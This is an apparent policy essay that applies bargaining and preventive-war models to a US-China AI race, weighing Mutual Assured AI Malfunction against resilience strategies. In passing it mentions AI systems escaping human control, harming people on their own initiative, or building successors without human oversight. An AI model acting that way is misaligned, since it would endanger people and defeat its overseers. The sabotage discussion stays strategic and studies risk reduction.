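Commitment problems are most dangerous when one side is growing stronger. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its future strength, and a declining state would like to accept the guarantee. But both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may launch a preventive attack while it still can.

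Suppose the stake is worth 1 in the present and 4 in the future. B has an even chance of winning a conflict today, but only a 0.1 chance once A's AI program matures. The winner gets everything from then on, and each side loses 0.2 by fighting.

If B strikes now, it can expect 0.5 × 5 − 0.2 = 2.3. To persuade B to wait, A could let it have the whole present stake, worth 1, and promise it a large share of the future. But A will not keep a promise that leaves it with less than it could later win by fighting, which is 0.9 × 4 − 0.2 = 3.4. B can therefore count on at most 0.6 from the future, so waiting is worth at most 1.6. If A later gives B only what B could win by fighting, which is 0.1 × 4 − 0.2 = 0.2, waiting is worth 1.2. B attacks in either case, and each side ends up with 2.3 on average. An even split would have given them 2.5 each, but A cannot commit to that.

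Now suppose retaliation raises the damage each side suffers from conflict to 2. Striking is then worth only 0.5 to B. Waiting is worth at least 1 if A lets B have the present stake, because the most A can take later is all of the future stake. B therefore waits, so the threat of retaliation solves the commitment problem.

This changes if A's lead would also remove B's ability to retaliate. Suppose once its AI program matures, A could defeat B with certainty and suffer no harm. A would then have no reason to leave B any share of the future, so the most B could get by waiting is the present stake of 1.

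| Cost of conflict to each side today | Could B still retaliate later? | Value to B of striking now | Most B could get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 | Yes | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | No | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | No | 0.5 | 1 |

The ability to retaliate discourages an attack, but a side that fears losing that ability may attack before it does. At a cost of conflict of 1, B has reason to wait only if it expects to keep its ability to retaliate. If B will keep it, some credible deal can satisfy B once the cost exceeds 0.55. If B will lose it, the cost must exceed 1.5. Even that may not be enough if B's leaders expect something worse than losing the stake, such as the end of their regime. If that future has a value of −1, waiting is worth at most 0, so B attacks even at a cost of 2.

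An agreement can itself shift power. Powell discusses territory such as the Golan Heights, which gives its owner a military advantage, so a state that concedes it must expect further demands. A state that accepts limits on chips or training may likewise be weaker in the next round of talks. Fearon showed in a 1996 model that such bargaining need not end in war if each concession shifts the balance only slightly. Powell finds that a sudden jump can cause war, but only if it is fairly large. If fighting would destroy a fraction d of what is at stake, a jump of d/(1 − d) in one side's chance of winning is enough to ensure war. For d = 0.2, that is a jump of 25 percentage points.

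Powell considers jumps of that size implausible when the stake is a river or a mountain pass. Automated AI research might produce one if it moved as quickly as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. States would then have good reason to agree on a limit well before either side could start such research, and to introduce it in small steps.

### Could an AI lead end retaliation?

A lot therefore depends on whether advanced AI would leave the weaker side able to retaliate. In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it would, at least among nuclear powers. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense.

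A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions, so even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could make the strike harder by using decoys, moving its weapons at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a rival could smuggle bombs into the country or deliver them underwater. Fearon points to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia appears to have developed partly out of concern about American missile defenses.

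Economic growth from AI would not solve the problem for the leading side. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, where the stronger side can throw the weaker. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where the winner may be the side that cares enough to run the higher risk.

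If Fearon is right, the relevant rows of the table are those in which B can still retaliate, and B has much less reason to attack early. But his argument mainly concerns conquest and coercion over vital interests. A government might doubt that it could credibly threaten nuclear war over a lost market or a slow decline into economic dependence. Fearon also sets aside the possibility that AI could control people's minds, and he offers no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own initiative. Nuclear weapons would not deter such systems, so safety terms against loss of control would be just as valuable even if nobody could win an AI race militarily.

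Governments might also reach the wrong conclusion. Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Leaders who wrongly think a rival's AI will soon disarm their country face the same temptation as B in the last row, but with their regime's survival at stake.

### Preventive attacks in an AI race

Mueller notes that most ways of attacking a rival's AI project, including assassinating its researchers, are familiar from efforts to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. But he doubts that China would necessarily want to use them. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at most important tasks, and then copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack would interfere with that plan.

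*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war over AGI. Another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyzes three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds attacks more likely when a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent a rival's.

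In the power-shift model, the side that attacks is the one whose position is about to get worse. A state with a monopoly is in that position as soon as others start catching up, so it may be the one to attack even though its rival has more to fear. It may also believe that its new capabilities will protect it from the worst of the retaliation. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state wants peace so that it can keep growing, but it also cites Germany and Japan as rising states that went to war.

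The case for a preventive attack also assumes that the attack would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expresses doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. If B's strike delayed A by only a few months, it would provoke A's retaliation, and the shift in power would still happen.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, infers from the work on preventive attack that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. People who explain to governments how much AI could change the world may therefore increase the danger. Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI to a nervous rival, although he admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

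A state can also have a motive to attack even if the balance of power is steady. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a choice that most models of war leave out, between paying for deterrence every year and attacking to try to eliminate the threat. Over a long enough period, deterrence may cost more. A standoff over AI would likewise require each side to keep paying for surveillance, hardened data centers and new means of sabotage. An agreement could reduce those expenses, which gives two states a reason to prefer it even if they trust the standoff to hold.

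Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each state does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is somewhat surprising, since expecting to deal with each other again often makes cooperation easier to sustain. In this model, the power to hurt each other does not produce restraint. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes shared dangers that accumulate and that the states cannot escape by hurting each other, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals. Even then, the cooperation is mainly limited to keeping dangerous AI from spreading.

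### Would more openness help?

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the 2025 collection, thinks the greatest danger comes from uncertainty rather than from AI's power. She expects a long period before AGI in which governments misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions. Governments could count nuclear missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's project is defensive will tend to assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

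Kreps concludes that a faster and more visible race could be safer than a slow, secretive one. She argues that governments would not have to open their laboratories, because outsiders could use published test results, energy use and the scale of computing to estimate a project's progress. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the same collection, thinks speed is itself a danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

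Openness would help with the bluffing described above, because B would have no reason to gamble on a low offer if it knew how strong A was. Whether openness also helps with shifting power depends on what it reveals. In the example where conflict costs 0.2, suppose B thinks A's program has a 20 percent chance of success. If the program fails and the balance stays even, waiting is worth at least 2.8 to B. If it succeeds, waiting is worth as little as 1.2. The weighted average is 2.48, more than the 2.3 from attacking, so B waits. Proof that A was about to succeed would make B attack. If the odds were reversed, B would attack without proof, and proof that A was failing would prevent the attack.

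Powell gives a historical example in which knowledge made war more likely. In the 1930s, British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. As their uncertainty faded, they became more willing to fight. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

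In a 2014 article, Debs and Monteiro are more optimistic about openness. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack can deter the state from making it. If the rival cannot see it, the state may try to complete it before the rival can react, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. Openness therefore helps most when it comes early, while the state can still hold back. For AI, this favors reporting plans for large training runs over announcing results.

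### Inspections that reveal targets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring under an arms control agreement must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Where no level of monitoring does both, the two sides keep arming even though both would rather not. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

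To check a limit on automated research, B's inspectors might need to know where A's data centers are, how they get their power and what software they run. The same information would help a saboteur. Suppose A values the limit at 3 units more than a race and would lose 10 units in a successful attack. A can then accept inspections that raise the probability of such an attack by up to 30 percentage points. If B will trust A only with inspections that raise it by 40 points, they cannot reach a deal.

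Mutual capacity to retaliate can make inspections easier or harder to accept. If A's ability to retaliate deterred half of the attacks that inspections would make possible, the added risk would fall to 20 points, and A could accept the inspections. But if B became better at sabotage, everything its inspectors learned would be more dangerous to A. Inspections are easiest to accept when each side could punish an attack but could not use what it learned to stop the other from retaliating.

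Mueller mentions a very different response, in which the United States deliberately leaves its AI infrastructure vulnerable. B would then keep some ability to stop a project that threatened it and would have less reason to strike early. But he notes that a state cannot maximize both protection and vulnerability, and that the policy would be hard to carry out because American AI is spread across several private companies.

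### The fear of a first strike

A state may attack preventively because it fears what its rival may become in later years, or preemptively because it expects its rival to attack soon. Powell shows that an advantage from striking first can leave no division that both sides prefer to attacking. Suppose that whoever strikes first has a 70 percent chance of winning, and that war destroys a fifth of a prize worth 1. Each side can then expect 0.56 from striking first, and no split of the prize gives both sides that much. If war destroys two-fifths of the prize, striking first is worth only 0.42, and any split that gives each side at least that much can keep the peace. By agreeing to talk, a state gives its rival the chance to strike first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) likewise describe this as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power.

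More destructive weapons help in this example, but only because the first-strike advantage stays the same. *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) studies a harder case, in which fear is also a motive for attack. In its model, if both sides have the same information, larger arsenals always favor peace because they make attacking a peaceful rival less rewarding. If each side is slightly unsure what the other knows, it must also worry that the other will attack out of fear. Larger arsenals can then make peace either easier or harder to maintain.

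The following numbers, which are invented, show how. Peace is worth 10 to each side throughout.

| Arsenals | Striking a peaceful rival | Both strike | Holding back while the rival strikes | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| Larger, but easy to destroy | 8 | 2 | −2 | 67% |
| Large and able to survive a strike | −20 | −22 | −24 | 6% |

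The larger arsenals in the second row reduce the value of an unprovoked attack from 9 to 8, but they also make it much worse to wait while the rival strikes. Compared with attacking, a state that holds back gains 2 if its rival is peaceful and loses 4 if the rival attacks, so it will hold back only if it thinks peace is at least twice as likely as an attack. When both arsenals can survive a strike, attacking first ruins the attacker and does little to reduce the damage, so even a suspicious state will hold back.

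Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that unequal strength can favor peace. A much stronger state has little to fear from a weaker one, so the weaker one has less reason to expect a preemptive attack. An AI race between two closely matched states could frighten both more than a race with a clear leader would, even though close rivals have more reason to want a truce.

Nuclear submarines resemble the last row of the table, but many means of sabotaging AI resemble the second. A secret way into a rival's data centers works only until the rival finds and closes it, so in a crisis a government might use it early for fear of losing it. Inspections under a safety agreement could increase that fear, because the inspected state would have to examine its own systems closely and might find the secret way in before the inspectors arrived.

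## The proposal to deter AI races by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they think the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. They predict that states will disable any rival project that could give one country sole control of superintelligence, and they want governments to turn this danger into a stable form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). However, a government that must use its means of sabotage early or lose them may start a conflict that nobody wanted. The strategy also includes measures to stop dangerous AI from spreading and to keep the United States competitive, but MAIM bears most directly on agreements between rivals.

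### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole possession of superintelligence would threaten every other state's survival, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that such a state would have AI scientists and engineers better than any human ones, so it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. They write that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. If a state lost control of its superintelligence, even its allies would be in danger.

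In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state would get so far ahead. AI might improve steadily enough for rivals to keep up, a rival could steal the leading model, and nuclear powers could probably protect their ability to retaliate. In a comment beneath the article, a defender of MAIM agreed that states would have less reason for sabotage if they were confident the gap would stay small. But the commenter argued that if automated research greatly sped up progress, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. Much of this disagreement is about how fast automated research would go.

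Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, objects on different grounds. Because nobody could safely conquer a well-defended nuclear state, he sees less reason to take "costly or extreme policy measures" out of fear that a rival will reach AGI first. Sabotaging a nuclear power's leading industry would surely be such a measure. His objection does not apply to the danger that a rival might lose control of its AI.

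Hendrycks and colleagues claim that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

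Rivals would then have a motive and the means, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to act. Hendrycks and Khoja add that this would not take much foresight from political leaders, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure. They argue that governments now treat training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centers as outrageous, and that a leader would have to be very confident that a rival was about to dominate the world before risking war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms adapt to strategic conditions, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

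The proposal's conclusion is that states will hold back because they expect sabotage. A state that raced anyway would face an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses. These run from covert interference with a project, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, to wider hostilities. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that starting with mild measures gives the racing state a chance to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether harsher ones are necessary. MIRI is a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, but the essay is part of a series that does not represent the views of everyone there.

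To make mistakes less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss which projects they would disable and to develop ways to distinguish those projects from ordinary AI services. They also want data centers to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

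Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, treats it as a forecast that countries will use force to stop their rivals from racing. The defender who commented on the earlier article said it was both, because AI projects are vulnerable now and states should work to keep them that way as the technology changes, for example by agreeing to keep their computing power in a few places. On this reading, states could not rely on MAIM for long without negotiating, because they would have to agree on how to keep their projects vulnerable.

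### What the threat is supposed to win

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims both that treaties need the threat of force behind them and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a threat might persuade a rival to negotiate but fail to keep it from breaking the agreement years later, once its data centers had become harder to attack.

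Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". In their account, states begin with what they can do alone, which is to spy on one another and prepare sabotage. Each would rather be able to see and influence its rival's project than take part in an all-out race. Inspections can then supplement the spying, and states can more easily accept a halt to development because each side can detect a violation and stop it. They also think that threats can push reluctant states into arrangements that benefit everyone. They write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The proposal can therefore substitute for an agreement at first and lead to one later.

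Using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace is in some tension with using it to win inspections. In the earlier example with three no-agreement outcomes, states facing open conflict would accept far more burdensome inspections than states in a secure standoff. If MAIM worked so well that nobody raced or carried out sabotage, neither side would concede much for inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that a standoff without inspections would never be that secure. States would then open their data centers because they feared that deterrence would fail.

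Domestic politics could also affect what a threat achieves. Wildeford and Delaney imagine China threatening an American project. The United States could keep racing and risk an attack, or negotiate a slowdown for both countries. Negotiating might be better for the United States, but opponents could portray the talks as giving in to blackmail. Antiwar feeling could instead push a government into a settlement it should have refused.

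### Preemption instead of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's weapons are likely to survive, and its response is very likely to succeed. Nuclear weapons do not escape their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly lacks the obvious red line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and that the other three features are in doubt.

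Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, but MAIM rests on preemption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's project once it considers the project an imminent threat. They also expect less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, because it has to hold for only some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

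Their "preemption" is closer to what other writers call prevention, since the rival may have no attack planned. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) described the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this description better fits the state trying to dominate everyone else, and they regard sabotage of its project as self-defense.

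The capacity to disable a rival's AI project and the capacity to retaliate can work against each other. If state A starts automated AI research, state B's ability to disable the project gives A a reason to stop. But A's ability to retaliate gives B a reason to leave the project alone, which makes it safer for A to continue. A mutual capacity to retaliate could therefore weaken Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The two states might then race openly, which would make a limit on the research more valuable to both but leave B with less leverage to demand one.

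Wildeford and Delaney consider the risk of escalation the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Suppose B would lose 10 if A's project succeeded, and sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping it. Sabotage then reduces B's expected loss by 5. If B would lose 20 from A's retaliation, it will attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 25 percent. If A hardens its project so that sabotage has only a 20 percent chance of working, B will attack only if it thinks that chance is below 10 percent.

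B could avoid retaliation by hiding its role in the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney count uncertain attribution as a weakness of MAIM, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can deter A even if A would never learn who was responsible. They are right, and secrecy may even make B more willing to act. But secrecy does not help B bargain. To demand inspections, B has to tell A what it wants and what will happen if A refuses, so A will have a good idea whom to blame if sabotage follows. B therefore has to risk retaliation to gain the leverage that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

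### Red lines that nobody can check

MIRI's essay assesses MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on Mazarr's earlier work. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to several of the same objections, which they attribute to David Abecassis.

| Condition | Doubt in MIRI's essay | Reply from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A state must cross the red line to do what the rival fears | AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance in small steps | A huge fleet of AI systems building their successors without people would clearly justify disruption |
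| The rival can monitor the red line | The research might succeed before anyone notices it | Most projections allow months or years |
| The rival can communicate the red line clearly | AI abilities improve together and are hard to predict | A vague line can work and become clearer through talks |
| The rival is able to carry out its threat | Sabotage would probably only delay a project | Large data centers, weak security and fragile supply chains leave projects exposed |
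| The rival is willing to carry it out | Open attacks could escalate | States will come to accept sabotage as self-defense |
| The threat outweighs the gain | Delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance | Threats can still slow a project and make it less reckless |
| The threatened state responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could lead it to take extreme risks | No state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response |

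According to the essay, the red line is MAIM's main weakness, and the argument about leverage is circular. B needs inspections to learn whether A has crossed the line, but hopes to get them by threatening sabotage if A crosses it. A has little reason to give in, since B cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

B could escape the circle by threatening any large data center that A closes to inspectors, because B can already see the data center and would easily notice the refusal. But B would have to be willing to attack a data center that might only be serving customers. According to the essay, threats against targets with no clear link to dangerous AI could win inspections, but there is no known precedent, and states would probably resist such blackmail.

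The essay argues for drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Rivals could monitor these more easily, though some of AI's benefits would arrive later. It also mentions a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data center in an airstrike. Unlike that proposal, MAIM starts with the threat of force and is meant to lead to an agreement, so it would at first have to work without agreed inspections.

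Hendrycks and Khoja think that spying and vague red lines are enough to begin with. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws use imprecise words such as "reasonable" and still constrain behavior. If talks failed to make the line clear, a mild act of sabotage could show the rival that it had gone too far. This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but B still needs to know roughly what A is doing.

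In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that B would know even that. Governments can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which are harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American counterparts. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it, and development is spread over many laboratories, some with several sites. Spying can itself provoke a crisis, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress may also help the spy's country catch up.

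Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake the stockpile for a bid for superintelligence and attack. If American spies missed a new kind of model, China might get superintelligence without resistance. Each side also knows the other could make such mistakes, so each may be tempted to strike first.

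False alarms could outnumber real ones. As a rough illustration, suppose one in ten large projects is a bid for dominance, and B's spies flag 90 percent of the real bids and 20 percent of the ordinary projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag 9 real bids and 18 ordinary projects, so two-thirds of the alarms would be false. If inspections cut the share of ordinary projects flagged to 2 percent, about five in six alarms would be real.

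A state with only ordinary projects would benefit from those inspections too, because each project's chance of causing a false alarm would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent. This is perhaps the strongest argument for Hendrycks and Khoja's pathway to cooperation. Two states that cannot agree on any limit might still agree to inspections so that neither attacks by mistake. The argument is weaker if a state keeps military secrets in the same data centers, or if it is behind and hopes to hide how fast it is catching up. Arnold expects states to spread false information about their progress to avoid sabotage.

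Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. A system with inspections and agreed responses seems safer than a race in which states attack whenever they feel threatened. But governments could also promise not to attack each other's AI projects at all. If they kept that promise, a false alarm would do much less harm.

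### What a state loses by stopping

Rehman and colleagues object to the idea that sabotage deters. A state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, but continuing gives it some chance of success, so it might as well continue.

In an earlier example, racing alone was worth 12 if it succeeded and 1 if a rival sabotaged it, and mutual restraint was worth 10. The table below varies the value of holding back and shows the effect of wider attacks that lower the racing state's payoff by another 10 whenever the sabotage succeeds.

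| Value of holding back | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter | Chance needed if wider attacks are added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No chance is high enough | 52% |
| 4 | 73% | 38% |
| 7 | 45% | 24% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |

The objection is correct in the first row, where a state that holds back is no better off than one that suffers sabotage. It becomes weaker further down the table, as holding back becomes more valuable. A rival's promise to hold back too could increase that value, so an agreement could make the threat of sabotage more effective, and the threat could also make an agreement more effective.

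The breadth of the red line matters for the same reason. If it forbids only fully automated research, a state that complies can keep developing AI by other means and loses relatively little. If it forbids large concentrations of chips, as MIRI's essay suggests, rivals can verify compliance more easily, but a state that complies gives up far more. A red line that is easier to monitor may therefore need a stronger threat.

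The essay argues that sabotage alone would probably be too weak to deter AI races. Developers could restore an earlier version of a damaged model or rebuild their hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. The essay also draws on its author's experience of tabletop exercises, in which sabotage slowed AI projects without stopping them. A state that wanted more than delay would have to threaten targets outside the AI industry, which would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment and raise the risk of war.

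According to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, even the threat of destruction probably would not be enough to deter a race. If leaders consider losing their country's sovereignty worse than mutual destruction, they will keep racing. In the table's terms, such leaders value holding back less than any outcome their rivals could threaten.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and colleagues that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Threats against especially dangerous methods could lead that state to choose safer ones, and it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race no matter what once it expected this response. Slowing a race and making it less reckless would be worth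 something, but it is a smaller achievement than the original promise that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

Sabotage may also appeal more to the state that is behind. Mueller compares it to trading a rook for a queen, since the state accepts damage to its own project to damage a better one. This affects the bargaining as well as the risk of attack. If an exchange of sabotage would reduce the leader's payoff by 5 and its rival's by only 1, the rival's position if talks fail improves by 4 relative to the leader's. Under Nash's formula, half of that, or 2, would move to the rival in any deal. The leader could make a nuclear threat to prevent this. Mueller writes that such threats can work even when others doubt the state would carry them out, because even a small chance of catastrophe is frightening. But no one would expect a nuclear response to subtle or limited attacks.

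### Alternatives that rely less on threats

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr rejects threats of preventive attack. He argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on striking first to keep order. He and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because neither side could be sure when the other had become dangerous.

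He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. AI might become far better than people at some kinds of work years before others, and new discoveries would still need testing and manufacturing, so no country would suddenly gain power over all the rest. He is more worried about a growing number of separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen or AI systems causing harm on their own. Destroying a rival's data centers would do little about most of these.

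Mazarr's alternative begins with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programs. He admits that promises alone won't solve the problem because the two countries trust each other too little, but he thinks they could support further measures, including coordination against terrorist use of biological weapons. Each country would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would build resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and AI accidents and recover from them. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium.

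Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Both strategies recommend much of the hardening that MAIM discourages. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a heavily protected AI project as a sign of hostile intent. Mueller writes in his 2025 chapter that most protective measures do little to make a rival insecure, because they add little offensive power. Mueller is right if B fears an American attack, since better-protected data centers do not make one much more likely. But if B fears what the AI in those data centers will become, Hendrycks and Khoja are right, because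 protection takes away B's last means of stopping that AI.

Mazarr can reply that B would have nothing so urgent to stop if the transition were gradual. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the pace instead, his strategy could leave B facing a dangerous project that it has promised not to attack and could not disable anyway. Neither he nor Frelinger and Mueller offer a way to halt a rival's automated research. That gap will seem serious to people who think loss of control is likely, but it may be acceptable to those who expect war to come first.

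### How resilience affects bargaining leverage

Resilience to sabotage improves a state's bargaining terms without any new threat, because the state loses less if talks fail. In the earlier example with 20 to divide, a race with sabotage on both sides left each state with 1. If A hardens its data centers so that B's sabotage lowers A's payoff by 0.5 instead of 2, A's no-agreement payoff rises to 2.5. A's share of a deal then rises from 10 to 10.75, and B's falls to 9.25.

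B can recover the 0.75 by hardening too. Both sides then expect 2.5 without a deal and 10 with one, so the terms return to what they were at the start. But each side now gains 7.5 from agreeing instead of 9, so it will tolerate less intrusion from inspectors. If the alternative to a deal is open conflict, resilience on both sides makes that conflict less harmful and so gives them somewhat less reason to agree.

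The effect is different if the threat of sabotage was holding both sides back. If hardening makes sabotage useless, the standoff gives way to a race. Two states like those in the earlier example, which preferred the standoff to an agreement, would now prefer an agreement to the race, assuming neither expects to win. A leading state that feels safe from sabotage may value the race much more highly and lose interest in agreeing to a limit.

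Resilience would have to be quite thorough to end sabotage. Mueller notes that a defense that leaves some weak points open may be of little value, because an attacker can target them. He also points out that a low chance of success does not discourage an attack that takes almost no resources. Some ways of interfering with AI take very few. A state that relies on protection may therefore still need to identify attackers and threaten them with retaliation.

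How a state protects its AI facilities also affects whether it can accept inspections. Mazarr lists hiding, dispersing and hardening facilities, and building spares. Hiding stops working once inspectors learn where everything is, while hardening and spares still protect the state after an inspection. In the earlier example about inspections that reveal targets, A valued a limit at 3 more than a race and would lose 10 in a successful attack, so it could not accept inspections that raised the chance of such an attack by 40 percentage points. If spare capacity cut the loss to 5, A could accept an increase of up to 60 points, and the deal would become possible.

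A country can also become more resilient to coming second. Research published by RAND in 2026 suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could let countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. A government that believed this would have less reason to sabotage the leader, and the leader would have less reason to fear an attack. That government would also have less reason to offer concessions for limits meant mainly to stop its rival from winning. Its interest in safety terms would then depend more on the risk of accidents and misuse, which could hurt it whoever was ahead.

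## Whether a standoff takes the place of an agreement

The argument that retaliation weakens the incentive to agree rests on the idea that a standoff can substitute for a treaty. On this view, a state whose threats already restrain its rival would gain little protection by signing, and it would have to accept inspections and give up options it might later want.

The strength of the argument depends on how effective the threats are. Suppose B's AI program could do A harm worth 20, and an agreement that prevented all of it would place a burden of 3 on A. If A's threats already prevent 90 percent of the harm, the agreement would prevent only the remaining 2, which is less than the burden, so A refuses. If the threats prevent 60 percent, the agreement would prevent the remaining 8, so A signs.

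### Dangers that threats leave in place

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who both work at MIRI, consider how much threats alone could achieve. In their Threat of Sabotage scenario, which closely resembles MAIM, AI progress stalls without any international cooperation. The table compares this scenario with three others by how much of each danger they think would remain.

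| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States build the means to stop dangerous AI, then halt it together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races for control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
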